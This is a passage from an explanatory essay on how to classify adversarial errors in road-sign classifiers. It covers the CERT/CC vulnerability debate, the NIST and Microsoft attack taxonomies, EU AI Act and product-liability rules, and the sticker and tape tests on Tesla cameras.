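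ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both approaches to AI in road vehicles. It covers errors caused by faults or by functional insufficiencies, and calls for a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also calls for developers to specify, check and maintain the training data. If a stop-sign detector's training pictures include no signs with stickers, the developers should have looked for that gap. But the document does not prescribe a worst-case accuracy, so developers still have to choose one and justify it.

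### A vulnerability in a method

In security, "vulnerability" is a broader term than "malfunction". It covers any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A vulnerability can result from a design decision or a change in the surroundings. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that classifiers had no vulnerability involving stickers on stop signs until there were self-driving cars.

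In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a note on neural networks trained by gradient descent. CERT/CC warned that anyone who can influence the inputs can force such networks to make arbitrary mistakes, using seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. It called this "a vulnerability in the algorithm". One of its examples was a 2019 test on a closed road, in which stickers on the road made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. CERT/CC did not notify any companies because the note was not about a particular product.

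According to the note's formal claim, an attacker can give a picture any other label with a change smaller than "some arbitrary" ε. This is false if it means every ε, however small, because a small enough change will usually leave a network's answer the same. If it means only that some ε is large enough, it is true of any classifier that uses more than one label, and so too weak to be useful. How well a network resists attack at a particular ε depends on its training. The best defended CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench also learned by gradient descent, yet it still labels most pictures correctly under attack when ε is 8/255.

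CERT/CC knew of no complete solution. It recommended training on attacked examples and protecting the model with the safeguards any software needs. It warned that cleaning up the inputs or hiding the gradient fails against attackers who know about the defence.

Spring and colleagues, who include three of the note's four authors, then asked whether this vulnerability should have a CVE number. Security teams use these numbers to track flaws, and US civilian agencies are in effect required to patch only the flaws that have one. They found several reasons to assign a number:

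- Under the CVE rules, an issue that violates a product's security policy should count as a vulnerability. An acceptable error rate could be such a policy, and an attacker can break it by submitting inputs that would otherwise be rare.
- The rules give a whole method one number if there is no secure way to use it. MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints of files, already has one, and nobody knew a secure way to train a network by gradient descent.
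- A number might bring the problem to the attention of companies that use such networks, since the research was not reaching them.

There were also reasons against it:

- Nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for fixing it.
- Many organisations must fix numbered flaws promptly, and this one had no fix beyond general precautions.
- Some networks never receive inputs that an attacker controls.
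- The usual severity score assumes a reasonable worst case, which for a method with so many uses includes a car crash. The score would be 10.0, the maximum.

They made no recommendation. The rules favoured assigning a number, but several analysts at CERT/CC thought the problem was a "weakness", a general type of flaw that can occur in many products. The analysts had the better case, because telling someone that gradient descent is vulnerable does not tell them whether their own product is in danger or what to change.

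Spring and colleagues also considered assigning vulnerability numbers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two widely used person detectors. Advice for a specific model can be specific too, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools them is much harder to make. But every released model would have unresolved entries, since none could withstand attackers who knew its defences.

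Both approaches are still in use. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, lists the general problem as a weakness in *CWE-1039*, which mentions altered road signs and road markings. Single products can still get their own CVE numbers. Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in with a face or fingerprint, got one for a flaw that could let an attacker with local access pass as someone else. MITRE's *CVE-2025-26644* attributes the flaw to this weakness. *CVE-2025-26644* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the severity as medium, at 5.1. That is far below the 10.0 for the method as a whole, because the score applies to one product with a known use.

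NVIDIA, which makes chips and publishes AI models, objects to assigning CVE numbers to the models themselves. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a fooled model is applying its parameters as trained, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit hostile inputs. It compares the model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query that a website passed on without checking.

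This allows Windows Hello to receive a number, because it is an application. But the comparison is poor, because the database returns the correct result for a query it should never have received, whereas the classifier returns a wrong result even when it applies its parameters correctly. The repair may also belong in the model. Spring and colleagues mention a 2019 flaw in Apple's Face ID, which Apple fixed by improving the machine-learning models.

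### Attacks and accidents

NIST's guidelines, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), give security teams a shared vocabulary. They define an evasion attack as one that changes the input to a trained model, and a poisoning attack as one that interferes with training. Attacks are white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing, and grey-box in between. The guidelines also sort attacks by whether they compromise privacy, availability or integrity. Adversarial examples violate integrity, meaning they make a system "misperform against its intended objectives". Applying that definition requires knowing what the system is for.

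The guidelines leave out errors that occur without an attacker. A team from Microsoft and Harvard covers both kinds. Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, call a failure intentional if an attacker caused it, and unintentional if the system produced a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Microsoft used their scheme to change how its engineers check machine-learning products for threats. Applied to a stop-sign detector, it gives these results:

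| Why the detector fails | Category |
|---|---|
| Someone designed stickers to fool it | Intentional: adversarial example in the physical domain |
| Fog or a noisy picture | Unintentional: common corruption |
| A country whose signs look different | Unintentional: distributional shift |
| The wind has knocked the sign down, and nobody tested for that | Unintentional: incomplete testing |

The scheme helps identify who is to blame, but it is less useful for judging the detector, because a sticker has the same effect on the camera whatever the motive for putting it there. The scheme also defines integrity as an assurance that only authorised people can modify the system. Someone who puts stickers on a sign does not modify the detector, and Kumar and colleagues note that such attackers seem to violate no access rules. NIST's definition of an integrity violation fits these attacks better. The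 difference could matter in court, since laws against hacking often depend on unauthorised access.

Real attackers also tend to use simpler methods than researchers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with certainty. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing a gradient. In the second half of 2020, a US face-recognition service recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks. The methods included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

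### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name in Article 15, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions for use must declare their accuracy and how it was measured. They should also be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

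The EU AI Act treats deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. Article 15(5) requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err. So researchers' "robust accuracy" mostly measures what the Act treats as cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares the legal terms with the research and examines the difficulties of applying them.

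The Act sets no minimum for worst-case accuracy, so a network that fails under every gradient attack could still comply if nobody can plausibly alter its inputs. The same network would probably not comply if it were used at a border gate. Article 13 also addresses reliability gaps directly by requiring the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the declared accuracy.

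As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

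Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts ordinary cars and other products under the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. The Commission must instead take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A car maker therefore cannot use Article 15 to decide whether a camera's error is a legal failure.

A court may have to decide the question sooner. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because a third party also contributed to the damage, for example by placing stickers that caused a crash, but the victim still has to show that the car was defective.

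### Road signs with stickers and tape

Two tests with road signs show how to reach a verdict on an error. The first is the sticker experiment mentioned earlier, whose final version Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018. Their classifier for American signs was 91% accurate on its test pictures, but the stickers made it classify a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". They then designed stickers for a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs. These worked in 80% of still pictures and 87.5% of video frames.

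The second test used production cars. In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi of the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3. Two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye read the sign as 85. With automatic cruise control on, a car began to speed up towards 85 mph.

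Mobileye replied that it had not designed the camera for self-driving. The intended use matters because a driver who is watching the road can correct a wrong number on a display. But in these cars the cruise control could take its speed from the camera, so the reading had to be good enough for that too. Eykholt's classifiers were research networks, and nobody had promised that they could guide a car.

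The right answer was still 35 mph, because tape does not change the legal speed limit. The stop sign also still required drivers to stop.

Anyone can read the stop sign with its stickers. It is less clear whether drivers would misread the altered speed limit sign, because Mobileye said that it could fool people as well. Showing it to drivers at normal speed and distance would test this. Drivers also know what limits to expect. Only one road in the United States, in Texas, has a limit of 85 mph, so someone who glimpsed that number in a town would suspect the sign.

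A camera that reads road signs has to cope with small marks, because signs get dirty, fade and collect stickers without any help from attackers. A maker has a better case for excluding patterns that someone optimised against its network from the inputs the system must handle. The strip of tape is close to ordinary damage, even though the researchers found it while looking for an attack.

The tests do not show what the networks learned. Eykholt and colleagues designed separate stickers for each classifier, so their two successes do not show that the classifiers learned the same pattern. Mobileye's network is secret. McAfee tested a newer Mobileye camera only briefly and found that it did not make the mistake. This suggests that the task was possible, but it does not explain why the older camera failed.

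Altered signs are probably too rare to change a camera's overall accuracy much, but misreading a speed limit of 35 as 85 could kill someone. The error rate per video frame also differs from the error rate per sign. Eykholt's first classifier misread the stop sign in 84.8% of frames. If those errors were independent, it would have a 96% chance of reading the sign correctly in at least one of 20 frames. Consecutive frames look alike, so the errors are not independent and the true chance is probably lower.

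How the car combines the frames therefore matters. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign readers of several commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of one system, but most did much worse than the original research suggested. One likely reason is that many cars store a sign once they have read it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to prevent every correct reading, whereas a false sign may need to be detected only briefly. These results support a complaint in *Securing AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, that published attacks tend to ignore real-world obstacles such as changing light and redundant sensors.

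The 2016 cars have a reliability gap, assuming that drivers can read the taped sign and that the specification gave only an overall accuracy. If the specification required the camera to read signs with small marks at a stated rate, and the camera fell short, the error is a malfunction. Either way, the maker has to tell owners and should have the car compare the camera's reading with a map before speeding up. Eykholt's classifiers, judged as research networks, did not fail.

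An error can also be a task mismatch as well as a malfunction or a reliability gap, because a mismatch concerns the cause.

| Verdict | Answers that lead to it | Who has to act | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The right answer is clear, and the classifier misses a requirement that covers such inputs | The supplier repairs or replaces it | Treating one wrong label as proof when the requirement is a rate |
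| Reliability gap | The right answer is clear and the intended use includes such inputs, but the only requirement is an overall rate, which the classifier meets | The supplier measures and reports the errors, and the user adds safeguards | Relying on clean accuracy in conditions that the test did not cover |
| Task mismatch | Tests show that the classifier uses a pattern that training rewarded but people did not intend | Whoever chose the data and the training objective changes them | Inferring the cause from how strange the error looks |
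| No failure | The new label fits the altered input, or the agreed use excludes such inputs | The tester corrects the test, or the user keeps to the agreed use | Deciding what the use excludes only after an accident |
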